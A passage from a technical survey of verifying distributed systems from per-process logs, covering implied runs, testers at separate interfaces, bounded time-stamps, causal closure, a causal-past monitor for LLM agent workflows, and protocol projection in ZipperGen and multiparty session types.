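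For truncated logs, they suggest two further verdicts. The run gets a weak pass if the method can use up all the entries but the specification requires more events. The result is inconclusive if the method gets stuck after at least one log has run out, since the missing entries might have let it continue. A run fails only if every attempt gets stuck while all the logs still have entries.

This is too lenient, because a log also runs out when its process has finished. In the mixed run at the power plant, the method can read both clients' logs to the end before it gets stuck on the stores, so its verdict is "inconclusive" even though all four logs are complete and together prove the accident.

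Mahe, Bannour and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Interaction-Based Offline Runtime Verification of Distributed Systems with Lifeline Removal*, solve this by changing the specification during the check:

1. If a log has run out, delete all of that process's remaining events from the specification.
2. Otherwise, take the next entry of some log, provided the specification allows that event next.
3. If all the logs run out, the run passes. If every sequence of choices gets stuck, the run is forbidden.

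Once the Planner's log runs out, the method deletes the Planner's remaining events. The Executor's receipt then no longer depends on an unrecorded send, so the logs pass. The mixed run fails because the two stores remain inconsistent after the clients are deleted. Mahe and colleagues prove that the method passes a set of logs exactly when the set is a multi-prefix of some allowed run. The problem remains NP-hard.

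The method reduces the search in two ways. If an entry can correspond to only one event in its own process's part of the specification, the method follows that reading and ignores the alternatives. It also looks ahead in each log separately and abandons a line of search as soon as any log can no longer continue. In one family of examples, the first process's opening message can belong either to a loop or to the section after it, and both readings turn out to be wrong. Without looking ahead, the method must work through the second process's whole log to discover this, examining $n+4$ situations, where $n$ grows with the length of that log. Looking ahead reduces the number to three, however long the log is.

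Looking ahead can only rule runs out, since an implied run passes every separate check.

The evidence left in a truncated log depends on where the log stops. At the power plant, the first entry from each store is enough to prove the accident, because UR's log begins with "inc" and NA's with "double", and no allowed run has that combination. But if either store's log is empty, the other three logs always fit an allowed run. The method treats an unobserved process the same as one whose recording stopped before its first event, so an examiner who is missing a log has only a group observation.

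### Testers at separate interfaces

Sometimes an examiner cannot read a system's internal logs and sees only the inputs and outputs at its interfaces. Suppose the system under test is the Executor, which has one interface for plans and another for approvals. It confirms every approval with the message "noted". It must carry out a plan if the approval has already arrived, and refuse the plan otherwise. One tester plays the Planner and sends a single plan, while another plays the Reviewer and may send an approval.

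| | Planner's tester | Reviewer's tester |
|---|---|---|
| Correct Executor, approval arrives first | send plan, receive result | send approval, receive "noted" |
| Correct Executor, plan arrives first | send plan, receive refusal | send approval, receive "noted" |
| Faulty Executor that refuses every plan | send plan, receive refusal | send approval, receive "noted" |

The faulty Executor produces the same pair of logs whether the plan or the approval arrives first, and a correct Executor also produces that pair when the plan arrives first. If the Reviewer's tester sends no approval, refusing the plan is the right response. So two testers who work independently cannot expose this fault, even if they pool their logs afterwards. The fault would show in the Executor's own log, which records the order of arrival.

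Dan and Hierons distinguish three levels of observation. With local observability, each tester compares its own log with the specification. With tester observability, the testers pool their logs, but the system's internal processes stay hidden. Global observability adds the logs of those processes.

Checking each user's log separately can miss faults. For example, a specification may have a loop in which a process sends $a$ to one user and $b$ to another in every round. If the first user receives two $a$s and the second receives one $b$, each log is correct on its own, but no allowed run contains both. Checking the users' pooled logs exposes this fault. However, pooled checking of a single observation is NP-complete if the specification has loops or choices, although it remains easy for a specification with just one loop and no choices. If parts of the specification can run in parallel, pooled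 checking is NP-complete even for two processes. Separate checking also becomes NP-complete, unless the number of parallel parts has a fixed limit.

Could a designer find out in advance whether the testers' pooled logs will be enough? Stavros Tripakis proved in 2004 that no algorithm can always answer this for two observers. Let $L$ be the set of everything the system might do and $K$ the part of it that is correct, both recognisable by finite automata. $K$ is jointly observable if some function $f$ of the two logs always gives the right verdict:

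$$\rho \in K \iff f(\rho{\upharpoonright}1,\ \rho{\upharpoonright}2) = 1 \qquad \text{for every } \rho \in L.$$

Such a function exists exactly when no correct behaviour produces the same two logs as an incorrect one.

Post's tiles show why this is undecidable. Suppose one observer sees only the numbers of the tiles and the other sees only letters. In a correct behaviour, the system outputs each tile's number followed by its top word, and in an incorrect one, each number followed by its bottom word. (A tile with the same word on both halves would solve the puzzle on its own, so we can leave such tiles out.) With the tiles $(aab, a)$ and $(b, abb)$, the two behaviours for the solution 1, 2 are:

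- Correct: 1, a, a, b, 2, b
- Incorrect: 1, a, 2, a, b, b

In both cases the first observer records 1, 2 and the second records $aabb$. Two such behaviours exist only if the tiles have a solution, so an algorithm that decides joint observability would solve Post's correspondence problem.

The proof resembles the earlier one for two processes, but in that case the examiner could detect the forbidden run by reading both logs. Here, even combining the logs is not enough, because none of them records how the numbers and letters were interleaved.

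Robert Hierons proved a related result for testing. When each tester sees only its own interface, no algorithm can always decide whether a test could distinguish two finite-state machines with several interfaces. A sketch with tiles makes this plausible, though it is not Hierons's own proof. The first machine can output any numbers and any letters. The second can produce every pair of logs except those in which the letters spell both the top words and the bottom words of the numbered tiles. A finite machine can do this by choosing either the top or the bottom words and outputting each number with its word, until it outputs a wrong letter or ends one of the two sequences too early. Only a solution to the puzzle could then distinguish the machines.

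A tester can still decide whether any test up to a given length would work, because only finitely many behaviours are relevant. As with the search for implied runs, there is no general way to calculate what length is sufficient.

### When a tester cannot tell when to act

The faulty Executor goes undetected because the testers cannot control the order in which their messages arrive. To catch it, the Reviewer's tester would send an approval and then the Planner's tester would send a plan. If the Executor refused the plan, it would be faulty. But the Planner's tester cannot see the approval, so it does not know when to send the plan. Waiting for a minute may work in practice, but without a limit on delays the approval could still arrive after the plan, so a refusal would not prove that the Executor is faulty.

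This is a controllability problem. In a fixed sequence of inputs, a tester can tell when to send its input without help if it sent the previous input or received a response to it. In the Executor's test, the step before the plan takes place entirely at the other interface.

Testers can solve the problem by sending messages to each other outside the system:

1. The Reviewer's tester sends the approval.
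2. The Executor confirms it with "noted".
3. The Reviewer's tester sends "go" to the Planner's tester.
4. The Planner's tester sends the plan.

A causal path now leads from the arrival of the approval to the arrival of the plan, so a refusal proves the fault. The Planner's tester can detect the fault from its own log, which shows "go" before the plan. The Reviewer's tester must wait for the confirmation before sending "go", because the approval and the plan travel on different channels and the plan could otherwise arrive first.

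In larger tests, a separate coordinator can exchange these control messages with all the testers. Dan and Hierons stress that even after a perfectly timed test, someone still has to compare the logs with the specification.

Coordinating the testers also makes some timing faults less likely to appear. An Executor might handle the plan and the approval correctly in either order when they arrive well apart, but lose the approval when the plan arrives a millisecond after it. Testers that always wait for "go" are unlikely to trigger this fault. To find such races, a team also needs runs in which the testers act without coordinating, even though the logs of those runs are harder to judge.

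If the system can respond to the same input in several ways, a fixed sequence of inputs may not be enough, and each tester needs a strategy that depends on what it has seen. Hierons proved that no algorithm can always decide whether independent testers have strategies that are guaranteed to bring a system into a given state, or to tell two states apart. The question becomes decidable if the testers report every event to a coordinator before anyone makes the next move, because they then act as a single tester, but the system must stay idle while they confer.

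## Attaching causal information to messages

A separate log leaves out how its events relate to events elsewhere, and pooling the logs restores this information only after the run. Bhateja and Mukund propose putting part of it into every log during the run, by attaching a tag to each message that the system sends anyway:

1. When $p$ sends a message $m$ to $q$, a transport layer at $p$ computes a tag $t$ and sends the pair $(m,t)$.
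2. The layer at $q$ uses $t$ to update its own records and passes $m$ on to $q$.
3. The tester logs both $m$ and $t$.
4. The tester compares this log with a tagged specification, in which every message has the tag that the layer would give it in an allowed run.

The system has no access to the tags, so nobody has to modify it, and the layer sends no messages of its own.

### Why the name of a graph node is not enough

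The simplest tag names the graph node that a message belongs to. This works for the earlier example with four processes, in which $p$ sends $s$ the same message in both allowed runs. In the forbidden run, $p$'s log is correct only if this message has the first run's tag, and $s$'s log is correct only if it has the second run's tag.

Other forbidden runs still pass. Bhateja and Mukund give an example with two loops that share a node. All four processes exchange messages in the shared node. A message passes between $p$ and $q$ in the left loop, and between $r$ and $s$ in the right loop. A run may take both loops, but it must go through the shared node between them. In the forbidden run, $p$ and $q$ take the left loop while $r$ and $s$ take the right one. Neither pair receives a message from the other pair's loop, so every tag fits the log it appears in.

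Node tags are also hard to generate because, at a branch, the layer would have to pick a node without knowing which one the system is about to enter. Bhateja and Mukund therefore want tags that are local and deterministic, so that each layer computes them by a fixed rule, using only the events at its own process and the tags it has received.

### Bounded time-stamps

The scheme they choose comes from *Bounded time-stamping in message-passing systems* (Mukund, Kumar and Sohoni, 2001). It solves the gossip problem, in which a process $q$ that receives a message from $p$ must decide, for every other process $r$, whether $p$ or $q$ has more recent information about $r$. Numbering the events makes this easy, because a higher number means a more recent event, but the numbers grow for as long as the system runs. The scheme instead reuses a fixed set of labels.

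A time-stamp in this scheme contains:

- a new label for the message itself;
- the label of the latest event of each process in the sender's causal past;
- the labels of all unacknowledged messages, meaning those whose senders have had no sign, direct or indirect, that they arrived;
- the causal order of all these events;
- for each of these events, the same two lists of labels as they stood when it happened.

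The labels are unordered, so $q$ can't compare them directly. When $p$ and $q$ have different labels for $r$'s latest event, $q$ first works out which events lie in both causal pasts. If $q$'s event for $r$ is one of them, $p$ has the more recent information, and otherwise $q$ does. To find these shared events, $q$ looks for events that are the latest of their process in one record and unacknowledged messages in the other. Mukund and colleagues prove that the most recent shared events are always of this kind.

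A process uses the older lists at the end of the stamp to tell which of its labels are still in use. If one of its labels no longer appears anywhere in its own records, no other process needs that label, so the process can reuse it.

Labels can be reused only if the number of unacknowledged messages is bounded. A producer that keeps sending to a consumer without receiving acknowledgements can't reuse any label, because every earlier message may still be in transit. With at most $B$ unacknowledged messages per channel and $N$ processes, the first two lists contain at most $N + BN^2$ events, and the protocol needs more than $(N+BN^2)^2$ labels. For $B = 4$ and $N = 5$, that is 105 events and just over 11,000 labels.

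### Why the question becomes decidable

Suppose every tagged log in a run occurs in some allowed run. Even if the logs come from different allowed runs, their tags form a combination that the layer could produce. Bhateja and Mukund show this by going through the events in causal order. Every layer starts in a fixed state. A layer's state determines the next stamp it sends, and its state together with an incoming stamp determines its next state. Since each message arrives with the stamp it left with, every stamp in the run is the one that the layer would have generated there.

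The stamps are therefore accurate, so each channel has at most $B$ messages in transit. If $B+1$ messages were in transit from $p$ to $q$, $p$'s stamp on the last of them would list $B+1$ unacknowledged messages. No allowed run contains such a stamp, so $p$'s log would be wrong.

In the growing-channel example, allowed runs never have more than one message in transit from $p$ to $q$. In the forbidden run, $p$ sends its third message without any sign that the second one arrived. The stamp lists two unacknowledged messages, so the run fails before the backlog grows further.

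Tags also reveal the forbidden run built from Post's tiles. Process 1 receives one letter and sends the number 2, but the tag on the next letter shows that process 2 had not yet received that number. In an allowed run, process 2 would have waited for the number.

No implied run of the tagged specification exceeds the channel bound, so a computer can explore all the joint states of the projected programs, as it can when channels have a fixed capacity. Bhateja and Mukund conclude that 1-testability of the tagged specification is decidable for every locally synchronized graph.

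Tagging never makes a specification harder to check. If the untagged specification is 1-testable, so is the tagged one. Removing the tags from any implied run of the tagged specification leaves an allowed run, and the removed tags are the ones the layer would generate for that run, so the tagged run is also allowed.

Bhateja and Mukund also claim that $k$-testability is "hence" decidable for every $k$. Their proof supports this only when single tagged logs are enough, since larger groups are then enough as well. If single logs are not enough, the proof gives no method for deciding whether pairs would be.

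The same layer can help designers build a system. A program projected from the tagged specification can reject a message with an unexpected stamp. In the four-process example, $s$ would reject $p$'s message and get stuck instead of completing the forbidden run.

### A forbidden run that survives tagging

Time-stamps do not remove every implied run. In another example from Bhateja and Mukund, $r$ and $s$ each send a message to $q$, which then sends one to $p$. The specification allows two runs:

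- $q$ receives the messages from $r$ and $s$ in one order.
- $q$ receives them in the opposite order, and another message passes between $p$ and $s$.

In the forbidden run, $q$ receives the messages in the second order, but the additional message is missing. The stamps from $r$ and $s$ are the same in all three runs, because each is attached to its sender's first message. The stamp from $q$ records that both messages arrived but not their order. The logs of $p$ and $s$ therefore match the first allowed run, $q$'s log matches the second, and $r$'s log matches both.

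An algorithm can now detect this failure and report it with certainty. The designer could extend the stamps to record the order in which messages arrive, which would remove this run.

### What the stamps cost

Bhateja and Mukund give the length of a stamp as

$$O\big(B^2N^2(\log B + \log N)\big)\ \text{bits}.$$

For $B = 4$ and $N = 5$, with logarithms to base 2, this is about 1,700 times an unspecified constant. But the original paper by Mukund and colleagues proves a bound with $N^4$ in place of $N^2$, which gives about 43,000 times a constant. Their derivation supports the larger figure, because the stamp refers to up to $N + BN^2$ events and includes a list for each, which may itself have $N + BN^2$ entries. If both constants were 1, a stamp would take up about 5 kilobytes under the larger bound and about 200 bytes under the smaller one.

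The tagged specification can be far larger than the original, because the same chart may need different stamps each time the run reaches it. Let $s$ be the length of a stamp in bits, $K$ the number of messages in the largest chart and $M$ the number of nodes. Bhateja and Mukund estimate that there are up to $s^K$ ways to stamp the largest chart and that the whole graph may grow to size $s^{KM}$.

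This estimate uses the length of a stamp where it should use the number of possible stamps. A stamp of $s$ bits can have $2^s$ values, so the count for a chart should be $2^{sK}$. With 10-bit stamps and three messages, the published formula gives 1,000 possibilities, while the corrected one gives about a billion.

Both formulas also treat the stamps in a chart as independent, although the layer's state at the start of the chart determines all of them. A designer could therefore pair each node with each possible state of the layer. The number of pairs grows linearly with $M$ but exponentially with the size of the layer's records.

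A tester doesn't have to build this tagged graph, because a program can generate the expected stamps while it follows a log. But deciding in advance whether single tagged logs are enough still requires exploring the graph. The tests may also become very long, since their length depends on the paths through the graph, and Bhateja and Mukund consider this the main practical difficulty.

### Comparing whole causal pasts

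How much could a better tagging scheme achieve? A definition by Adsul and colleagues provides the limit. For a run $M$ and a process $p$, let $\partial_p(M)$ be the part of the run that consists of $p$'s last event and its entire causal past. Then $M$ is causally implied by $L$ if

$$\text{for every process } p \text{ there is a run } M_p \in L \text{ such that } \partial_p(M_p) = \partial_p(M).$$

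The causal closure of $L$ is the set of all such runs. In the surviving example, $p$'s causal past includes the order in which $q$ received its two messages. The only allowed run with that order contains the additional message, so the forbidden run is not causally implied.

A local, deterministic tag can depend only on the sender's causal past. Two runs with the same $\partial_p$ therefore give $p$ the same tagged log, whatever the scheme. If $\mathrm{cl}_{\mathrm{tag}}(L)$ is the set of runs that pass every separate check with tags, then

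$$L \subseteq \mathrm{cl}_{\mathrm{causal}}(L) \subseteq \mathrm{cl}_{\mathrm{tag}}(L) \subseteq \mathrm{cl}_1(L).$$

Bhateja and Mukund leave open how close a separate tagging layer with bounded stamps can get to the causal closure.

Adsul and colleagues prove that the causal closure of a regular specification is always regular, so a computer can construct it and check whether it contains forbidden runs. They start with a deterministic automaton for the specification and use bounded time-stamps so that each process can reconstruct the automaton's global state at the end of that process's causal past. A process accepts if the automaton could still complete an allowed run without any further action by that process. The construction builds the stamps into the programs, which makes it less suitable for testing than a separate layer. For arbitrary graphs, the question is again undecidable.

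They also suggest that designers could draw a simple graph and take its causal closure as the intended specification. A computer can then analyse the closure, even if it cannot be drawn as a message sequence graph.

The power-plant accident can go undetected even with complete causal pasts. The two stores never send anything, so no tag can record the order in which they updated their amounts. UR's causal past is the same as in the inc-first run, NA's is the same as in the double-first run, and the clients' causal pasts contain only their own messages. The mixed run is therefore causally implied, and no tagging scheme can expose it to an examiner who reads one log at a time. The same applies to the three senders with private partners, because no message passes between the pairs.

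Tags help only if the system sends a message that can carry the relevant information. Suppose each store confirms every update to the client before accepting the next one. The logs of the mixed run still look correct if the messages are untagged. If they are tagged, the stamp on UR's confirmation of "inc" records nothing from Client 2, while the stamp on NA's confirmation shows that Client 2's message had already arrived. No allowed run has this combination, so Client 1's log alone proves that the accident happened.

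### A merge decision in a team of agents

The methods so far help an examiner who reads the logs afterwards. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) presents a logic that lets an agent use causal information before it acts. The logic extends the conditions that an agent can check at a branch in ZipperGen, and it adapts an earlier logic, PT-DTL (Sen et al., 2004).

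Bollig's example is a team that reviews a code change. An Orchestrator gives the change to a TestRunner and a Security agent, which work in parallel and may update their reports later. The Orchestrator then proposes a merge to a Committer. The Committer may merge only if the latest information it has received, directly or indirectly, shows that the proposed version passed the tests and that the security scan found no critical problem in it.

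The condition on the tests is

$$@\text{TestRunner}\big((\textit{status} \neq \text{failed} \wedge \textit{status} \neq \text{pending})\ \mathsf{S}\ \textit{status} = \text{passed}\big).$$

The operator @TestRunner evaluates the formula in brackets at the latest TestRunner event in the Committer's causal past. The symbol $\mathsf{S}$ means "since", so the formula holds if the status was "passed" at some point and has not been "failed" or "pending" since then. A pass remains valid while the TestRunner runs further checks. When the TestRunner starts on a new version, it sets its status to "pending", so a pass for the old version no longer counts. A separate condition, $@\text{TestRunner}.\textit{candidate} = \textit{candidate}$, checks that the result belongs to the proposed version.

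In the critical run, the required tests pass but a later check fails. A simplified version of the TestRunner's log looks like this:

| TestRunner event | Status | Condition on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starts on the proposed version | pending | False |
| 2. Required tests pass | passed | True |
| 3. Sends a report to the Committer | passed | True |
| 4. A further check fails | failed | False |
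| 5. Sends an update to the Committer | failed | False |

When the merge proposal arrives, the Committer has received the report but not the update, which is still in transit. The latest TestRunner event in the Committer's causal past is event 3, so the condition is true. If the security result is also acceptable, the Committer merges the change.

A monitor that sorted all the events by time would place the failure before the merge and block the merge, but the Committer could not have known about the failure. Causal information lets an examiner distinguish an agent that ignored a test result from one that had not received it. The condition does not guarantee that the merged code passes every test. A team that needs a stronger guarantee has to add a message, for example by making the Committer ask the TestRunner for its final result before merging.

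News of the failure can also arrive indirectly. If the TestRunner had sent the Orchestrator any message after event 4, and the Orchestrator had received it before proposing the merge, the proposal would carry the newer status. The condition would then be false, even with the direct update still in transit.

### How the monitor works

Each agent keeps a vector clock, a list with one counter for every agent. In agent $A$'s clock, the counter for $B$ gives the number of $B$'s events in the causal past of $A$'s current event. For the latest of those events, $A$ also stores the truth value of every formula and every part of a formula, along with the values of any variables that the conditions read remotely. Every message carries a copy of the clock and these stored values.

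At each event, $A$'s monitor does the following:

1. If the event is a receipt, it compares the clock in the message with its own. Wherever the message has a higher counter for some agent, the monitor copies that agent's entries from the message. It then keeps the higher value of each counter.
2. It saves the truth values from $A$'s previous event.
3. It adds one to $A$'s own counter and updates $A$'s variables.
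4. It evaluates all the formulas and stores the results.
5. If the event is a send, it attaches the clock and tables to the message.

To evaluate a formula $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{S}\,\varphi_2$, the monitor only needs to store the formula's truth value at the previous event, not the full history. The formula is true now if $\varphi_2$ is true now, or if $\varphi_1$ is true now and the formula was true at the previous event.

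In the code-review run, the report raises the Committer's counter for the TestRunner to 3. When the update arrives with a counter of 5, the stored truth value changes to false. If these messages arrived in the opposite order, the older report could not overwrite the newer information, because its counter would be lower. The monitor therefore works even without FIFO channels.

Bollig proves that the monitor's result for every condition at every event matches the condition's truth value in the complete message sequence chart. The proof shows by induction that the counters and tables are correct after each event. Bollig also checked the theorem with the proof checker Lean, but this check does not cover the implementation's finite tables or the bounds on their size. The theorem does not guarantee that what agents store is true. If the TestRunner records "passed" after a failed test, the Committer's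 condition is still satisfied.

### Measured costs

Bollig measured the monitor's running time on a laptop processor. The tests used the code-review condition and artificial conditions made up of many comparisons with remote variables.

| Condition | Agents | Local event (ms) | Send (ms) | Receive (ms) | Data per message (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 4 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.072 | 1.2 |
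| 16 comparisons, 4 variables | 2 | 0.135 | 0.158 | 0.154 | 1.1 |
| 16 comparisons, 4 variables | 32 | 0.209 | 0.506 | 0.557 | 17.0 |
| 64 comparisons, 4 variables | 8 | 0.521 | 0.754 | 0.764 | 14.1 |
| 128 comparisons, 1 variable | 8 | 0.998 | 1.430 | 1.448 | 27.3 |
| 128 comparisons, 128 variables | 8 | 1.976 | 2.979 | 2.903 | 58.0 |

Even the slowest case takes only about three milliseconds per event, which is negligible compared with a language model call. The amount of data is a more serious problem, because every message has to include it and it grows roughly in proportion to both the number of agents and the size of the conditions. The timings exclude encoding, sending and storing this data, so the total overhead will be higher.

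Bollig also asked a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra to write two small workflows with such conditions, three times each. All six final versions gave the right results in the tests. In one attempt, the coding agent first put the "since" operator outside the @ operator, which made the condition refer to the history of the wrong agent, but its own tests exposed the mistake. The sample is tiny, but the error is easy to make because both placements of the operator give valid formulas.

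### Why the counters are unbounded

The vector clocks count events, so their values grow throughout the run. Bounded time-stamps avoid this growth but require bounded channels, which Bollig does not assume. Bollig, Fortin and Gastin (2018) prove in *Gossiping in Message-Passing Systems* that, if channels are unbounded, no deterministic protocol with finitely many states and messages can solve the gossip problem for three or more processes.

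Their proof uses a process $p$ that alternately sends a red message to $q$ and a blue one to $r$, and $r$ reports each blue message to $q$. At every receipt, $q$ must name the colour of $p$'s latest message in its causal past. Suppose $q$ first receives $k$ red messages and then a long series of reports from $r$. The first $k-1$ reports are about blue messages that $p$ sent before its $k$-th red one, so the right answer is still "red". From the next report on, it is "blue". To switch at the right moment, $q$ has to remember $k$, which can be arbitrarily large. It can't learn $k$ from the contents of the messages, because $p$ and $r$ send the same ones whatever $k$ is.

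A finite protocol exists if processes may guess and the protocol can reject a run that contains a wrong guess. Such a protocol is useful for proving theorems about automata, but it doesn't help a Committer that has to decide immediately whether to merge.

In practice, growing counters are not much of a problem, since a 64-bit counter won't overflow in any realistic run. Five of them take 320 bits, far less than the bounded stamps for five processes are likely to need. Bounded stamps are useful because there are only finitely many of them, so a computer can construct the tagged specification and decide whether separate logs are enough.

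## Protocols designed so that local conformance is enough

Tags are attached only to messages that the system already sends, so they could not expose the accident at the power plant. A designer who can still change the protocol can add messages instead. The designer writes one program for the whole team, and a compiler derives each agent's program from it, along with any extra messages the agents need to stay coordinated. This construction guarantees that the result is 1-testable, so the designer doesn't have to check.

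### One program for the whole team

ZipperGen, the tool behind the review workflow, works this way. Bollig and colleagues build every workflow from six constructs, and the projection translates each construct separately.

| Construct | Meaning | Result of the projection |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | Nothing happens | Nothing for any process |
| $\text{msg } A(x) \to B(y)$ | $A$ sends the values $x$, and $B$ stores them in $y$ | A send for $A$, a receive for $B$ |
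| $\text{act } A: y = f(x)$ | $A$ computes $y$ from $x$ | The same action for $A$ |
| $P_1; P_2$ | $P_1$ and then $P_2$ | For each process, its part of $P_1$ followed by its part of $P_2$ |
| $\text{if } c@B \text{ then } P_1 \text{ else } P_2$ | $B$ checks condition $c$ and chooses a branch | $B$ sends its decision to every other process that appears in either branch. Each of them waits for this message and then runs its part of the chosen branch |
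| $\text{while } c@B \text{ do } P_1 \text{ exit } P_2$ | $B$ decides before each round whether to continue | The same, with one message before each round and one on leaving the loop |

The function $f$ is opaque: the theory fixes the types of its inputs and outputs and assumes nothing else about their values.

Every condition in ZipperGen has one owner, the process whose name follows the @ sign. The grammar has no construct for a choice without an owner. The earlier example with four processes and one type of message contained such a choice, because $p$ and $r$ could each open a run but had no way to agree on which of them would.

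The messages that announce decisions are called control messages. Each contains "true" or "false" and a label for its construct. The label has a type that ordinary messages cannot use, so no process can confuse the two kinds of message. HasChor, an earlier library for deriving distributed programs from a global program, also broadcasts the values of conditions, as Bollig and colleagues point out.

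### The review workflow after projection

In the review workflow, the Planner owns the only condition. The Reviewer and the Orchestrator appear in the branch with a review, so both receive a control message. The Executor appears in neither branch, so it does not need one.

| Process | Derived program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make the plan and decide whether it needs a review. If so, send "true" to the Reviewer and the Orchestrator, and then the plan to the Reviewer. If not, send "false" to both and record that there was no review. In either case, send the plan to the Executor |
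| Reviewer | Wait for the control message. If it is "true", receive the plan, review it and send the critique to the Orchestrator |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the Orchestrator |
| Orchestrator | Wait for the control message. If it is "true", receive the critique. In either case, receive the result and write the summary |

An Orchestrator that takes messages in order of arrival gets stuck if the Executor's result arrives before the critique. The derived program avoids this by reading one particular channel at a time. It reads the control message "true" from the Planner's channel, then reads only the Reviewer's channel until the critique arrives. The result stays in the Executor's channel until the Orchestrator reads it. The control message is needed because an Orchestrator that always waited for a critique would wait forever when there was no review.

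A designer can also change the procedure without working out the consequences by hand. For example, if the designer adds an approval from the Reviewer to the Executor, the Executor now takes part in the branch with a review, so the next projection makes the Planner send the Executor a control message too.

### When extra messages are unavoidable

Bollig and colleagues use a loop to show that some workflows need control messages. Process $A$ tosses a coin until it comes up tails, and process $B$ performs one local step for each toss. The processes exchange no ordinary messages.

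Without control messages, an examiner may find five tosses in $A$'s log and three steps in $B$'s. Each log occurs in some allowed run, but the two together are forbidden. $B$ cannot avoid this, because it receives no information about how often $A$ has tossed the coin.

The projection makes $A$ send "true" before each round and "false" at the end. If $A$'s log shows five rounds and $B$'s shows three, their control messages do not match, so the logs cannot come from the same complete run. This works even though $A$ may be hundreds of rounds ahead of $B$. The projection does not need the earlier decision procedures for regular specifications, which do not apply here because the channel between $A$ and $B$ is unbounded and the specification is not regular.

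The power plant protocol needs only one choice, in which UR decides whether "inc" or "double" comes first. The protocol has a branch for each order. UR announces the order to NA and both clients, and each store takes the updates in that order. The mixed run would require UR's log to contain "true" and NA's log to contain "false" for the same message, which is impossible. This design adds three control messages, and the stores can no longer take updates in whatever order they arrive.

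The added control messages can outnumber the original messages. In the example of three senders with private partners, the three bits must contain an even number of 1s. $A_1$ can choose its bit and announce it to the other five processes. $A_2$ can then choose its bit and announce it to $B_2$, $A_3$ and $B_3$, which fixes the last bit. This adds eight control messages to the three ordinary ones, but the examiner can now check the logs one at a time instead of in groups of three.

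### What the theorems guarantee

Let $\llbracket P \rrbracket$ be the set of allowed runs of a workflow $P$, and let $\llbracket D_P \rrbracket$ be the set of complete runs of the derived programs. If "erase" removes the control messages from a run, the main theorem states that

$$\{\text{erase}(M) : M \in \llbracket D_P \rrbracket\} = \llbracket P \rrbracket.$$

The derived programs can therefore perform every allowed run and nothing else apart from control messages. As a corollary, they are free of deadlock, meaning that every partial run can continue to a complete one.

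The hard case in the proof is $P_1; P_2$, where one process may be far into $P_2$ while another is still in $P_1$. Bollig and colleagues' "Zipper lemma" shows that the remaining processes can always finish $P_1$ consistently with what has already happened in $P_2$. They formalised all their definitions and checked all their results with the proof assistant Lean 4. The checked version of the main theorem states explicitly that ordinary messages never contain control labels. The proofs cover the formal language but not the Python code that implements it.

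The theory defines $\llbracket D_P \rrbracket$ as the set of all complete runs in which each process's log is one that its own program can produce. So if each log passes its own check and every message has arrived, the whole run is allowed. The examiner needs the logs of all the processes, including control messages, but does not need to view them together. ZipperGen can keep such a record, since its database stores messages, control decisions and the results of actions.

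The theorems cover only finite runs and assume that every loop ends and every action returns. They do not guarantee that a particular scheduler will give each process its turn. A model call that never returns would still block the team, and Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts to future work. The theorems also do not establish whether a plan is sensible, a tool's result is correct or the team completes its task.

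### Workflows written by a model

Teams do not always know in advance how to divide up a task. ZipperGen therefore lets an LLM write a workflow while the system is running. It then checks the workflow's syntax and types, projects it and executes it. Any workflow that passes these checks has the same guarantees as one written by a person. By default, the LLM may only arrange supplied actions in sequence. It can use branches and loops only if the designer permits them.

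Bollig and colleagues tested this with the expression

$$(2-4)\cdot(2+3) + \frac{3}{3-x}$$

for $x = 2$ and $x = 3$. The model had to distribute the calculation among three calculator processes. When $x = 3$, the last term divides by zero, and the instructions defined the value of the whole expression as 0. Each model had ten cases and up to eight attempts at each.

GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow on the first attempt all ten times, but only six of the workflows gave the right answer. GPT-4.1 mini eventually produced ten valid workflows, nine of them correct, and GPT-4o produced eight, seven of them correct. GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models never produced a valid one. The wrong workflows ran without any coordination errors but set only the last term to 0, which gives $-10$. The checks cannot detect this kind of failure, which matters more than the success rates because the sample is small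 and the models are well behind those of late 2026.

### Multiparty session types

Programming-language researchers have worked on the same problem for more than fifteen years under the name "multiparty session types". A global type describes the whole conversation, and a projection derives a local type for each participant. A type checker then verifies each participant's program against its local type.

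Standard session types add no control messages, so participants have to work out what to do next from their ordinary messages. If they can't, the projection rejects the protocol. *An Automata-theoretic Basis for Specification and Type Checking of Multiparty Protocols* (Stutz and D'Osualdo, 2025) gives the example of an arbiter who tells either $p$ or $q$ that it is the leader. If the winner then informs the loser, both can wait for their first message. If the loser must write to the winner instead, the protocol fails, because the loser has not been told that it lost. ZipperGen could handle both versions, since the arbiter would announce its decision to both $p$ and $q$.

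The failed version is 1-testable, because its only complete runs are the two allowed ones. Its flaw is that $p$ and $q$ can both act as the loser and get stuck. Session-type researchers usually ask whether a protocol is implementable. Implementability, like safe realizability, also rules out deadlock.

Other protocols fail because of implied runs. *Complete Multiparty Session Type Projection with Automata* (Li, Stutz and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which $p$ sends $q$ either $o$ or $m$, and then $p$ and $q$ each send $o$ to $r$. The protocol requires $r$ to receive $q$'s message first if $p$ chose $o$, and $p$'s message first if $p$ chose $m$. $r$ gets the same two messages either way, so it cannot tell which order is required. If $p$ chooses $m$ and $r$ takes $q$'s message first, each of the three logs is correct on its own, but the protocol forbids the run.

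Classical projections also reject protocols that would work. They remove everything that does not concern a participant, then try to merge the remaining branches. This is fast, but the merge easily fails. In one protocol from Li and colleagues, $r$ can tell which branch $p$ chose by whether it receives an odd or an even number of $o$ messages. No earlier projection could handle this protocol. Li and colleagues instead use standard automata constructions to build a candidate program for each participant, then check whether the candidates work together.

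Whether an algorithm could always decide implementability was an open question until *Asynchronous Multiparty Session Type Implementability is Decidable* (Stutz, 2023) proved that one can for protocols with sender-driven choice that are always able to terminate. With sender-driven choice, one participant makes each choice by sending a message, possibly to different receivers in different branches. The proof reduces the question to safe realizability and gives an algorithm that may need exponential space, whereas the method of Li and colleagues needs only polynomial space. *Characterizing Implementability of Global Protocols with Infinite States and Data* (Li and Stutz, 2024) showed that the problem is co-NP-complete for finite protocols written out in full.

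Stutz and D'Osualdo proved that the problem becomes undecidable without the restriction to sender-driven choice. ZipperGen has a closely related rule that every choice has one owner, but its control messages remove the need to decide the problem.

A designer who relies on local checks also has to trust the projection. *What is a Good Projection?* (Masters and Yoshida, 2026) sets out general criteria for a correct projection and applies them to published ones. Eight meet the criteria. Four others are incorrect, because a program can pass the type check and then take a step after which it no longer fits the protocol.

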